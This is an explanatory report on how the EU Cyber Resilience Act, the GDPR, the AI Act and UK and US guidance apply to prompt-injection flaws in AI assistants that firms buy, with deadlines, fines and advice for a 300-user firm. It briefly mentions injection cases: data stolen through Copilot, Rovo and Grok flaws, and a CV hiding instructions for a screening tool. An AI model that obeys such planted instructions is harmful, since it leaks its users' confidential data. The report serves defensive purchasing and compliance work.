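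A firm with 300 users has little chance of rewriting a large vendor's standard terms. It can still ask for written answers before it buys, and choose a product whose administrator can switch off connectors and outside channels without the vendor's help. If two products are otherwise similar, these switches are more useful than a promise of quick notice, because the firm can use them as soon as it learns of a problem.

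### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain flaws and incidents in products sold in the EU. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported three days later that the reporting platform was live. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines:

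| Report | Actively exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

Fines for breaking the Act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

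Under the Act, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds organisations that support open-source software, to the extent that they take part in developing the product. A firm that only uses an AI tool has no duty to report under these rules, but it could take on that duty by giving its own customers an app with an AI assistant.

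Hosted tools are the largest gap. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, an installed app is a covered product, but a web application used only through a browser usually isn't. Browser extensions count as installed software. The Act also covers remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the product's manufacturer designed the processing software or is responsible for it.

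If people could use Tarn Valley's assistant only in a browser, the vendor would probably have nothing to report. But the vendor also supplies a desktop add-in, which falls under the Act, and the servers behind it may too. It is less clear what happens when the add-in relies on a model that another company runs. The guidance isn't legally binding, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out, and the Commission may still publish more on how the Act fits with the AI Act.

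Even in a covered product, a serious flaw may not have to be reported. The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A flaw that a researcher has only used to steal made-up data from a test account doesn't meet this definition. TechTarget notes that flaws patched before anyone exploits them don't have to be reported either. The flaws in Copilot, Rovo and Grok had no known real victims, so none would have triggered the 24-hour deadline for reporting active exploitation.

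The clock also depends on when the manufacturer becomes aware, which under the guidance happens once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says that a customer's complaint can start the clock just as an internal discovery can. A customer who suspects a theft should therefore include logs and times, because a vague complaint leaves the manufacturer more to establish before it is reasonably certain. Injections often leave few traces, so some thefts will never produce the evidence that the law requires.

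The 24-hour warning goes to the national CSIRT and ENISA, not to customers. The manufacturer must separately inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and tell them about any steps they can take. If the manufacturer is slow, the CSIRT may inform users itself. Because the Act doesn't say within how many hours the manufacturer must inform users, a contract with a fixed notice period is still useful even when the Act covers the product.

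Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Three of them will help with AI tools that the Act covers:

- Manufacturers will have to give users a single point of contact for reporting flaws, and it can't consist only of automated tools.
- They will have to handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. A manufacturer may repair only the newest version, provided that customers can move to it free of charge and without extra costs for adapting their systems.
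- They will have to test products regularly. Orrick reports that, under the guidance, repeating unchanged tests isn't enough and manufacturers have to consider whether new threats require new ones, which fits the evidence on adaptive attackers.

A theft may trigger other laws that bind the deploying organisation directly. If an injection exposes personal data, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless harm to people is unlikely. Tarn Valley can't leave this to its vendor, so its incident plan needs contact details for a lawyer as well as the vendor.

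### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act will add security duties for "high-risk" systems, which include tools that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires such systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Its examples include poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A CV with hidden instructions for the screening tool fits the general wording, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection.

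These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had taken effect. Until then, a firm that wants a recruitment tool to resist injection has to require this in its contract and test for it.

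For a high-risk system, most of the security duties fall on the supplier. The deploying organisation will have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An ordinary mail assistant usually won't count as high-risk, even if it can open every contract in the firm, because the high-risk categories are mainly based on risks to people's safety and rights.

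### British, American and joint guidance

The UK code is the most useful of the official texts for a firm that buys its AI tools. It sets separate tasks for developers and "system operators", which include businesses that deploy someone else's AI. Developers who can't resolve a threat have to tell the operators, who have to tell the users. Operators also have to tell users about model updates beforehand and re-run evaluations on models they intend to use. Ashurst notes that, under the code, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it before release. The code dates from January 2025, and the government planned it as the basis for an international standard.

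The joint guidance that the five countries' agencies published in May 2026 goes further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to start with small deployments. Taken literally, this rules out an assistant that reads confidential contracts. Many firms will use one anyway, but whoever accepts the risk should know that they are going against this advice.

The agencies also recommend being able to return an agent to a known good state, and automatically reducing its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Restoring an earlier version of a connector on the firm's own machines can be quick, but it may bring back an older flaw. Customers of a hosted tool usually can't choose an earlier version, so the right to disable features matters more. The agencies also warn that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect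 real conditions, which matches the results of the adaptive experiments.

In the US, NIST is preparing security controls for particular kinds of AI, with separate sets planned for language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The title of NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses the name the US government adopted for AI in September 2026. By 20 October 2026, the project page offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI, a different kind of system. An American firm that needs a checklist now can start with the joint guidance, since two US agencies helped to write it, and use the UK code to decide which tasks belong to the vendor.
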